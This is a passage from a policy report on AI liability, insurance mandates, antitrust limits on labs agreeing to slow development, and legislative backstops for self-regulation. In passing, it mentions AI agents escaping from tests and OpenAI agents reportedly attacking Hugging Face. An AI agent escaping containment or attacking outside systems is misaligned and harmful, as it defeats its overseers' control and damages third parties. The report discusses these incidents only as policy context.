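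Friedman suggests that rivals should normally owe nothing until the responsible lab has run out of money. This preserves the lab's own incentive to prevent harm, but it requires the lab to fail before its rivals pay. He worries that the failing lab might have been close to an important safety discovery, or that a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. The law could instead make rivals pay once damages passed a fixed sum or a percentage of what the responsible lab could afford, or it could let a public authority decide. It could also keep bankruptcy as the normal trigger and allow exceptions.

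Each rival would pay in proportion to its risk, which officials would estimate with a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges American banks according to their risk. But his suggested inputs mostly measure a lab's size. A lab could lower its share by training a smaller model, but not by doubling its safety staff. To reward care, the formula would need something like audit results.

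The plan gives rivals a motive to watch one another but no right to inspect anything. Friedman expects them to negotiate inspection rights themselves. They might agree on minimum safety practices and outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. Many of the largest American law firms have set up such an insurer, although they compete for clients. Friedman would include an exemption from competition law in the statute to remove any doubt that such agreements among developers are legal.

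Labs might also share more of their safety software. A tool that detects dangerous behaviour in a model is easy to copy, so the lab that builds it has trouble making money from it. Under Friedman's plan, the lab would benefit each time a rival used the tool, because it would be less likely to have to pay for a disaster that rival caused.

Friedman acknowledges that this approach depends on the underlying liability law. If courts rarely hold labs liable, their rivals have little reason to fear sharing the bill.

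### What a lab's care is worth to its rivals

In the example, the responsible lab would pay its $20 billion after a $100 billion catastrophe, and its four rivals would pay $20 billion each to cover the rest. The victims would receive $100 billion instead of $20 billion. But the lab could still lose only $20 billion, so the law alone would not change how much care it takes.

What changes is that each rival would now save $0.4 billion a year if the lab took care. The lab needs another $0.6 billion of payment or pressure to make care worthwhile. No rival has that much at stake, but two together do:

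| Rivals that contribute | Cost to each | Net gain to each | Gain to a rival that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 billion | –$0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2 | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 3 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 4 | $0.15 billion | $0.25 billion | – |

Each rival would rather let two others pay, a free-rider problem common in voluntary agreements. The labs could avoid these payments by all promising to take care. Each would spend $1 billion and save about $2 billion, because it would be less likely to cause a catastrophe or to have to pay for one at the other four labs. But a lab that secretly broke the promise would avoid spending the $1 billion and lose only $0.4 billion of the savings.

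The rivals therefore need to be able to see whether a lab is taking care, and at present they mostly cannot. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims. If an auditor caught a careless lab only half the time, the lab would still collect the rivals' bonus for taking care in half of all years, so the rivals would have to offer $1.2 billion instead of $0.6 billion. Two rivals could no longer afford that and three would only break even, so all four would have to join for any of them to gain.

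Liability could also make the evidence harder to find. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings may help victims in court. Rivals who had to share the bill for a catastrophe would have a strong reason to question a lab about its risks, but the lab's lawyers would have an equally strong reason not to answer. Friedman's plan is unlikely to work unless the law also gives the labs that might have to pay a right to that information.

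### Making labs buy insurance

An insurer can demand answers before an accident because it can refuse to sell the policy. Insurance can make firms careless (moral hazard), but the insurer has its own reason to inspect them, reward precautions and fund safety research. Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when accidents are rare and severe and hurt people other than the firm's customers. In the studies he cites, insurance tended to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent small releases worse.

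Existing policies almost certainly exclude the worst AI disasters, including attacks that disable power grids. Trout thinks a law requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of general cover would do little to fill this gap. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. He would instead require a handful of frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an insurer that has a strong financial rating and is not a captive.

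Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this much. People in the industry told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the sum insured each year, and he expects the market to fail well before $2 billion. The government could encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did for damage at their own sites. If they refused, it could make insurance companies cover the labs jointly, at a higher price. Trout prefers the mutual because the labs, as its owners, would profit from preventing accidents and could lend it engineers who understand the technology. Scholars on both sides of the debate about insurance agree that mutuals tend to be better than other insurers at preventing losses.

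Premiums alone would achieve little at this scale. If care cuts a lab's risk by 2 percentage points, it reduces the expected claims on a $2 billion policy by $40 million a year. Even an insurer that could measure the reduction perfectly would have no reason to offer a larger discount, and the lab would need a discount of $600 million. The insurer's power would come mainly from the mandate, because a lab that failed to meet the insurer's conditions could not legally operate.

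A much larger policy would combine well with Friedman's plan. Suppose an insurer covered the first $20 billion of the catastrophe, the lab paid the next $20 billion, and the four rivals paid $15 billion each. Care would save the lab $0.4 billion in premiums and $0.4 billion in its own expected losses, leaving a gap of $0.2 billion. Each rival would save $0.3 billion, so any one of them could now profitably fill the gap alone. Nobody sells a $20 billion AI policy, but the calculation suggests that insurance and residual liability could work better together than either alone.

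This assumes that insurers can recognise careful labs. Trout concedes that they may have to set premiums by crude measures, such as the scale of a lab's operations. Those would discourage labs from deploying models too widely but would not reward them for doing so safely. Insurers also have a poor record of anticipating new dangers, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during COVID-19. And they find it hard to prevent losses that criminals cause on purpose, which would include many of the worst misuses of AI.

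Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so might gain from a mandate, though he states that the company did not fund the research. Insurance also needs liability behind it, because a lab that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability cover. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Arnold argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

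### Where a shared bill could fail

Friedman answers the moral hazard objection most fully. If rivals pay only after the responsible lab has lost everything, the lab has no more reason to be careless than it has today. Its incentive to be careful would weaken if rivals paid sooner. If they took over after the first $10 billion, for example, care would save the lab only $0.2 billion a year, and two rivals would no longer gain by making up the difference. Friedman would reduce this problem by treating the rivals' money as a loan that the lab has to repay, or by denying the lab government grants. He adds that labs that expect their rivals to become reckless will watch them more closely, which is plausible only if they have some way to do so.

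Correlated failure is a more serious problem. A disaster at one lab could frighten investors away from all of them, just when the others had to raise $80 billion. If each lab could pay only $10 billion instead of $20 billion, the victims would receive at most $50 billion. Taking care would then save each of the five labs only $0.2 billion a year, and the four rivals together would just break even by persuading the fifth to be careful. Labs with a common weakness, such as the same testing contractor, might also cause harm at the same time. An ordinary insurer protects itself by covering many unrelated risks, which a pool of five AI labs cannot do.

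Unequal shares may be less of a problem than they seem. Suppose the catastrophe cost $60 billion and the rivals had to cover $40 billion. With equal shares, each would save $0.2 billion a year if the lab took care, and at least three would have to act. If a formula assigned them 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the two largest would together save $0.64 billion, enough to act without the others. The small labs would benefit without helping. But if the largest lab were the careless one, the smaller labs might have to pay for damage caused by a company they had little power to influence.

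A shared bill could also keep safe newcomers out. If a sixth lab joined the five in the example and took an equal share, it would owe $16 billion after any other lab's catastrophe. With a 1% yearly risk at each of the other five, its expected cost would be $0.8 billion a year, however careful it was. A start-up with only $1 billion could not lose more than that, but its investors could still lose everything because of a competitor's mistake. Charging labs by computing power and revenue would reduce the start-up's share. The nuclear scheme assesses only reactors of at least 100 megawatts, and an AI scheme could similarly leave out small developers, although a small developer can still build a dangerous model.

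Some disasters would cost far more than the labs could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, of which the five labs could together pay about 0.6%. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how investors could add money through catastrophe bonds. They would deposit cash in a separate company and receive regular payments from a developer, but lose some or all of the deposit if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. These bonds would help with a disaster that cost tens of billions of dollars. They would not pay for a pandemic, since all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion, by Trout's count. For harm on the scale of a pandemic, safety rules that apply before a model's release matter far more than how the bill is divided.

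### Two model bills from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted two liability bills for American states. Neither would make labs buy insurance or contribute to an industry pool.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability on frontier developers, as the law already does for activities such as blasting. Victims would not have to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that they usually couldn't, because the evidence is inside the labs. Strict liability would apply when a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

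In most cases, one developer would pay. If one lab built its model on another's, both could belong to the "chain of development", and a victim could then collect the full sum from either. For five years after release, a developer that published its model's weights would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving versions that other people made from them. But an unconnected rival would owe nothing. Strict liability would make a case against the responsible lab easier to win, but in the example the lab could still pay only $20 billion. Its victims would go without the other $80 billion, and taking care would still save the lab only $0.4 billion a year.

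The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product. It would cover much smaller harms and extend liability further along the supply chain. If a model was defective, its developer, distributors and the businesses that used it could be jointly and severally liable, provided their own conduct helped cause the harm. Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

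Joint liability along the supply chain gives victims more firms to collect from, but it may make the wrong firm pay. Suppose a lab and a hospital are both responsible for $1 billion of harm from a defective model, and a court puts the hospital's share at 10%. If the lab is bankrupt, the hospital could owe the whole $1 billion instead of $100 million. Both bills would void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability, because the institute objects to developers pushing responsibility onto smaller companies. But the product bill could also shift responsibility onto those companies whenever the developer ran out of money.

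Ramakrishnan would rather build on negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. To deal with the lack of evidence, he would let a case go to a jury when a model did something close to a crime, even if the victim had no further proof of carelessness. Friedman's plan could work with either approach, but it needs one of them, because the rivals pay nothing until a court has held the first lab liable.

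## Competition law and agreements between rival labs

Friedman expects labs that share a bill to agree on safety practices, and he would exempt those agreements from competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Judges assess most of these under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to produce less, as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to produce less are in this group because they leave customers with less to choose from and usually make them pay more.

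If five labs agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers go without those models, whatever the labs' motives. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) warns that a court could therefore treat a joint pause as illegal per se. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. If the five labs have 50 million paying subscribers between them, and a jury decides that a six-month slowdown made each subscriber overpay by $2 a month, the loss is $600 million and the award is $1.8 billion. The subscribers can collect all of it from any one lab. Federal antitrust law gives that lab no right to recover a share from the others, so the richest lab risks the most by joining the agreement.

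### Five kinds of agreement

The risk depends on what the labs agree to do.

| Agreement | Example | Main legal worry | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | A lab tells rivals how an AI agent escaped from a test | The reports may reveal business plans | Low |
| Common tests | All members use one test for help with biological weapons | Members may choose a test that suits their own models | Low |
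| Common minimum standards | All members protect their model weights in certain ways | The standard may shut out a rival without making anyone safer | Moderate |
| Refusing to deal with outsiders | Members stop supplying a lab that won't join | A group boycott | High |
| Delaying releases or slowing training | All members wait six months | Less output and slower innovation | Highest |

Incident reports become risky under competition law when they include commercial information. A lab can safely tell its rivals that an agent escaped through a faulty software package, and how to fix the fault. If it adds that the repair will push its launch from June to August, the rivals learn that they can delay their own launches too.

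Companies can also use safety standards against competitors. In the 1970s, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange for the society to send a letter casting doubt on a competitor's device, and his company's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

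A company can normally choose its own customers, but the legal risk grows when several companies agree on whom to exclude. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, cites Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members got exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Restricting access is sensible when it keeps a dangerous model from criminals, but it would be much harder to justify if it excluded a competitor that could use the model just as safely.

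### Safety as a defence in American courts

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not justify restricting competition by arguing that it was unsafe.

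AI labs could reply that the engineers' clients chose to hire them, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no dealings with the lab. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, especially if a failed test triggered the pause and outsiders monitored it. But no court has decided such a case, and a lab's lawyers will hesitate to let their client become the first defendant.

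A legal duty to regulate an industry gives a private body some protection from antitrust law. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to member firms of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959, the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court accepted in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that federal law required the Exchange to police its members, and that this duty could excuse some conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law. Silver still won, because the Exchange had given him no notice or hearing and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review its decision. In 1975, the Exchange won a similar dispute over fixed commissions, which the SEC did oversee.

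To exclude a lab, an AI body would therefore need to give the lab a fair hearing, and it would need the backing of a statute and of an agency that could reverse the decision. SAFA, as reported, would have neither a statute nor an agency behind it.

State governments can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only if they supervise it. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, a state agency. The board sent at least 47 letters telling people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth, for which they charged less than dentists did. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to give the board the state's immunity because no state official had actively supervised it. A supervisor must have no stake in the market, review the substance of each decision, and be able to veto or change it.

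If California let a board of AI executives block new models, an official who only received the board's annual report would not provide enough oversight. The state's new law on AI auditors is safer in this respect, because a government agency writes the criteria and engineers from competing labs only advise it.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements that limit production or technical development, which fairly describes an agreement to slow AI development. Such an agreement between American labs could still break this rule if they made it in California but it affected European customers.

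An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they get it wrong. A shared test for dangerous abilities could meet all four conditions. A slowdown by every leading lab would have difficulty meeting the last condition, and the Commission might also ask why each lab could not test its own models for longer instead.

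In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the three companies' technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

AI labs could make the mistake of agreeing to limit their safety testing. If they promised not to test any model for longer than a month, they would stop competing to be the most careful. A promise to test every model for at least a month would still let them compete to do more, but it carries more legal risk than an ordinary technical standard because it delays some releases.

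Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said she will invite the main labs to discuss how the EU can support a slower pace. Her statement shows political sympathy, but it does not exempt anyone from Article 101.

### Lawful routes to cooperation

One way American labs can reduce their antitrust risk is to use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks the act could cover well-designed safety research between labs. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger.

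In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies that are open, balance the interests of those affected, and allow appeals. The protection does not cover the companies that take part. Three labs that wrote standards by themselves would struggle to qualify, and even if they did, the law would not protect a side agreement to delay their models.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the Department intends to challenge it. In 2014, the Department said it did not intend to challenge a platform for sharing data about cyber threats from the company CyberPoint. Such a letter is useful for a defined project, such as a joint database of incidents, but the Department can change its mind, and states and customers can still sue.

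The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The President can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that follow it gain a legal defence against antitrust suits, including suits by customers. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

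Labs could plausibly use the Act to plan a joint response to an escaped AI agent. But Congress wrote it largely to help the country produce more, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to produce less. President Trump is also unlikely to sponsor a slowdown, since he has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

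A new statute could exempt one kind of cooperation from antitrust law, as Congress did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. It could instead order every frontier lab to stop when a model reached a dangerous threshold. Felstead points out that labs obeying such an order would not be conspiring. The order would also bind labs that would never have joined a voluntary pause. Labs can lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961, even self-interested ones. But an American statute would not protect a voluntary agreement from European competition law.

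### Amodei's request and the replies

The dispute over these rules became public on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and that safety work needs time to catch up. He proposes three steps: each lab admits embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

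Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step are legally difficult. He wrote that the government need not join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Such a waiver would protect the labs' conversations, but it would not clearly protect any limits they agreed on as a result. An ordinary agency waiver would also leave customers free to sue.

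Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied three days later without naming Anthropic. He said that, in his personal opinion, companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In August, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and welcomed signs that competitive models were getting cheaper to build, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Ferguson sees that competition as healthy, while Amodei thinks it is making the labs careless, so they are unlikely to agree on a waiver.

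Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators voluntarily, then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to be safer would make the same request.

According to Fladgate's summary, Mark Zuckerberg argues that labs don't need to coordinate because they already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. As with chemical plants, this argument is more plausible for accidents that damage a lab's own business than for harm to third parties.

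OpenAI did not ask for a waiver. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company need not wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on the day the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety, but object that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". As of 3 October, the court had not yet allowed them to represent other subscribers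 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and rivals can lawfully express the same opinion in public. Regular private talks between the companies could make an agreement easier to infer. The FTC can also act against an invitation to collude even if no agreement follows. It did so in 2006, after Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, used an investor call to set out how a price war might end. Amodei's request for government permission makes his essay look much less like such an invitation.

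On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios described the investigation as a probe over AI safety. The probe reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so Amodei's September proposal cannot have prompted it.

### Guidance and bills since September

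No general waiver appears to have followed. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a waiver only for conversations.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the Department was also reportedly considering updated guidance. This would fill a gap left in December 2024, when the Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

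Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still pressing in November to add chip export controls to that bill. As described, the exemption would cover warnings about danger but not an agreement to slow down.

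### Is antitrust law an obstacle or an excuse?

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for labs not to share incident reports or run common tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and Fladgate reports that they are negotiating a binding agreement to do so again. If a lab cites antitrust law as its reason for keeping a dangerous fault secret, officials should ask why it has not requested a business review letter.

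Fear of a lawsuit can deter a cautious company from cooperation that a court would allow. Anthropic has had this worry since at least 2024, when it asked for official guidance, two years before Amodei's essay. Clear guidelines would address most of that fear without an exemption from competition law.

Competition law is a real obstacle to an agreement to delay releases or slow training. Labs would have to commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating to make the agreement work, and Felstead points out that each of these steps would help prove an unlawful agreement. Officials who say that labs need no exemption are talking about legitimate safety work, and have not promised to tolerate a joint slowdown. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work is already lawful and that AI firms "do not need to coordinate"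 to make safe products.

Minimum standards fall between these cases. Labs could let an independent body publish whether each model passed a test, and each lab could then decide for itself whether to release its model. An agreement not to sell any model that failed would protect the public better, but it would look more like a restriction on output.

A lab can slow down alone without an antitrust exemption, as Anthropic did in November. For all the labs to slow down together, a law is safer than a private agreement with a waiver. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called regulation the most effective method, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. In November, he outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

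## How government takes over when self-regulation fails

Amodei's speed limits would bind the labs as soon as they became law. A legislature can also pass a law that takes effect only if the labs fail to regulate themselves. Such a backstop has five parts: a trigger, someone who decides whether it has occurred, a deadline, a rule that then applies, and an agency with the staff and powers to apply it.

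### What each part does

Suppose Congress let the five labs in the earlier examples run their own testing scheme, but also passed the following law. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, counts more than ten serious incidents at the labs in a year, then starting 60 days later, no lab may release a frontier model until CAISI has tested and approved it.

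The threat weakens if any part is missing. If the trigger were "a serious failure of self-regulation", lawyers could argue for years about whether one had happened. If labs counted their own incidents, they would have a reason to stop at ten, because the eleventh triggers government action. Without the 60-day deadline, officials under pressure from the industry could keep studying the problem. And if the law only told CAISI to start writing rules after the eleventh incident, the labs would carry on as before until the rules were finished.

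CAISI would also need enough testers. If five labs each released four models a year, they would send it 20 models a year. If testing each model took six person-months, CAISI would need ten full-time testers. With only five testers, it could test half the models, and the rest would wait or be released untested.

The simplest trigger is a date. Congress could make testing compulsory on 1 January 2028 unless CAISI found before then that the voluntary scheme worked. The labs would have to produce evidence of success. Unlike most voluntary schemes, this one would lead to regulation if the government did nothing.

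### A pyramid of penalties

The agency also needs penalties that its officials would be willing to use. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) arrange a regulator's responses in a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If the firm keeps resisting, the regulator moves up through a warning letter, a civil fine and criminal prosecution, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. Once the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

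If an AI lab skipped a required test, an official might first ask it to run the test, then send a formal warning, then fine it $5 million, and then suspend the model. A lab that believed the official would go as far as suspension would usually run the test when first asked. An agency whose only power was to close the lab would struggle to enforce the requirement, because nobody would shut down a company with millions of customers over one late test. Small fines alone might not be enough either, since a rich lab could keep paying them.

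Ayres and Braithwaite draw another pyramid for whole industries. The lowest level is self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The top two levels are ordinary regulation, first with discretionary penalties and then with automatic ones. To guard against regulatory capture, *Responsive Regulation* recommends giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations with firms.

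Robert Baldwin and Julia Black (2008) argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* that escalating enforcement one step at a time takes too long when the first failure could be a disaster. They suggest that regulators of catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the higher levels. A regulator can start with a reminder when a lab files a report late, but should start with an order to stop when a lab is about to release a model that has failed a test for biological weapons risk.

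### What a threat can buy

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, worked out how much a firm would do voluntarily to avoid a law that might never pass. Let M be what the law would cost the firm, p the chance that it passes, and V the cost of the voluntary measures. If those measures remove the threat completely, the firm gains by accepting them as long as

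V ≤ p × M

If a rule would cost a lab $500 million a year and has a 30% chance of passing, the lab's expected cost is $150 million a year. The lab would therefore accept voluntary measures that cost up to that amount.

| Chance that the rule passes | Most the lab would spend to remove the threat |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million a year |
| 30% | $150 million a year |
| 60% | $300 million a year |
| 90% | $450 million a year |

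A weak threat therefore leads to weak standards, unless the lab can find methods cheaper than those the law would require. If the lab could make its models as safe as the rule would for $140 million, a 30% threat would be enough to get the full benefit. Segerson and Miceli assume that voluntary measures have some such cost advantage.

The government may also settle for less than the lab would have been willing to spend. Suppose the rule would prevent $2 billion of harm a year, for a net gain of $1.5 billion, and has a 30% chance of passing. Its expected value to the public is then $450 million a year. A voluntary package that cost $150 million and prevented $900 million of harm would be better, with a net gain of $750 million. A package that cost $80 million and prevented $600 million of harm would also be better than the rule, with a net gain of $520 million, and the government will settle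 for it if the lab bargains well.

How much the lab would pay for the measures depends heavily on whether they remove the threat of a law. If they only reduced the chance of a law from 30% to 10%, the lab would pay no more than $100 million. If lawmakers learned from a voluntary scheme how to write a good rule, and this raised the chance to 40%, the lab's expected cost would rise by $50 million. The lab would then refuse to take part even if the scheme itself cost nothing.

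Labs can spend the same money on lobbying or safety. If a $20 million lobbying campaign cut the chance of a law that would cost a lab $500 million from 30% to 15%, the lab would save $75 million in expected costs. The most it would then spend on voluntary measures would fall by half, from $150 million to $75 million.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to the threat of new rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The paper uses membership as a rough measure of how likely a state is to pass new rules, although companies in those states may also have cared more about their local reputation.

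### American electricity after the 2003 blackout

American power companies operated under voluntary standards for decades before the government made them compulsory. After a large blackout in 1965, the companies founded a council in 1968 to write rules for keeping the grid stable. The council, later called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), could tell a company that it had broken a rule but could not fine it.

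On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. Its alarm software had broken down, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force from the two countries found that companies had violated NERC's standards, and it recommended making the standards mandatory, with penalties.

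In 2005, Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as the official standards body, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. NERC still writes the standards. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and a fine imposed by NERC cannot take effect until at least 31 days after it notifies FERC. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

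NERC, the electric grid's standards body, is the best precedent for turning an industry body into a regulator. It already had the standards and the experts, and it had been asking for legal backing since the 1990s because it thought competition had weakened voluntary compliance. But nobody had agreed in advance on what would trigger a government takeover. The grid ran on voluntary standards for 37 years until Congress acted in response to a disaster, and almost two more years passed before the new standards became mandatory.

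A strong backstop also leaves gaps where no mandatory rule applies. After power plants froze in Texas in 2011, federal and industry investigators recommended better protection against cold, but such protection remained voluntary. In February 2021, plants froze again and more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

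### The British press penalty that never took effect

In 2011, the British public learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry recommended that the press regulate itself through a body that met independent standards. Parliament added an incentive to join such a body in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, but the government never brought it into force.

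In an English court, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher that had not joined a recognised regulator would usually have had to pay both sides' costs even if it won. If each side had spent £100,000 on a libel case, a newspaper with a true story could have won and still had to pay £200,000 in costs. A newspaper that had joined could have settled such disputes through cheap arbitration.

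Section 40 had a clear trigger, a judge would have applied it, and the courts already had the power to award costs. But it could not take effect until a minister signed an order, and the law set no deadline for signing. Ministers who wanted good coverage had a reason not to sign. Newspapers campaigned hard against the section, and they had a serious argument that a rich person could have used it to frighten a small paper away from a true story.

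Most national newspapers joined a new body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which never applied for recognition. The only recognised regulator, Impress, attracted mainly small publishers. In 2018, the government announced that it would not bring section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A separate provision that exposes publishers outside a recognised regulator to higher damages did take effect, but the large publishers still did not join one.

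The threat still had some effect. IPSO can fine a member up to £1 million, a power its predecessor lacked, although it imposed no fines in its first decade. Publishers who thought the penalty might arrive built a somewhat stronger body than before and had no reason to strengthen it further once the danger had passed, which is roughly what the bargaining model predicts.

Lawmakers regulating AI could avoid Britain's mistake by writing the start date into the law. They should also choose a penalty they would be comfortable imposing, unlike Britain's, which was hard to defend because it would have punished newspapers for publishing the truth.

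### Europe's code of practice

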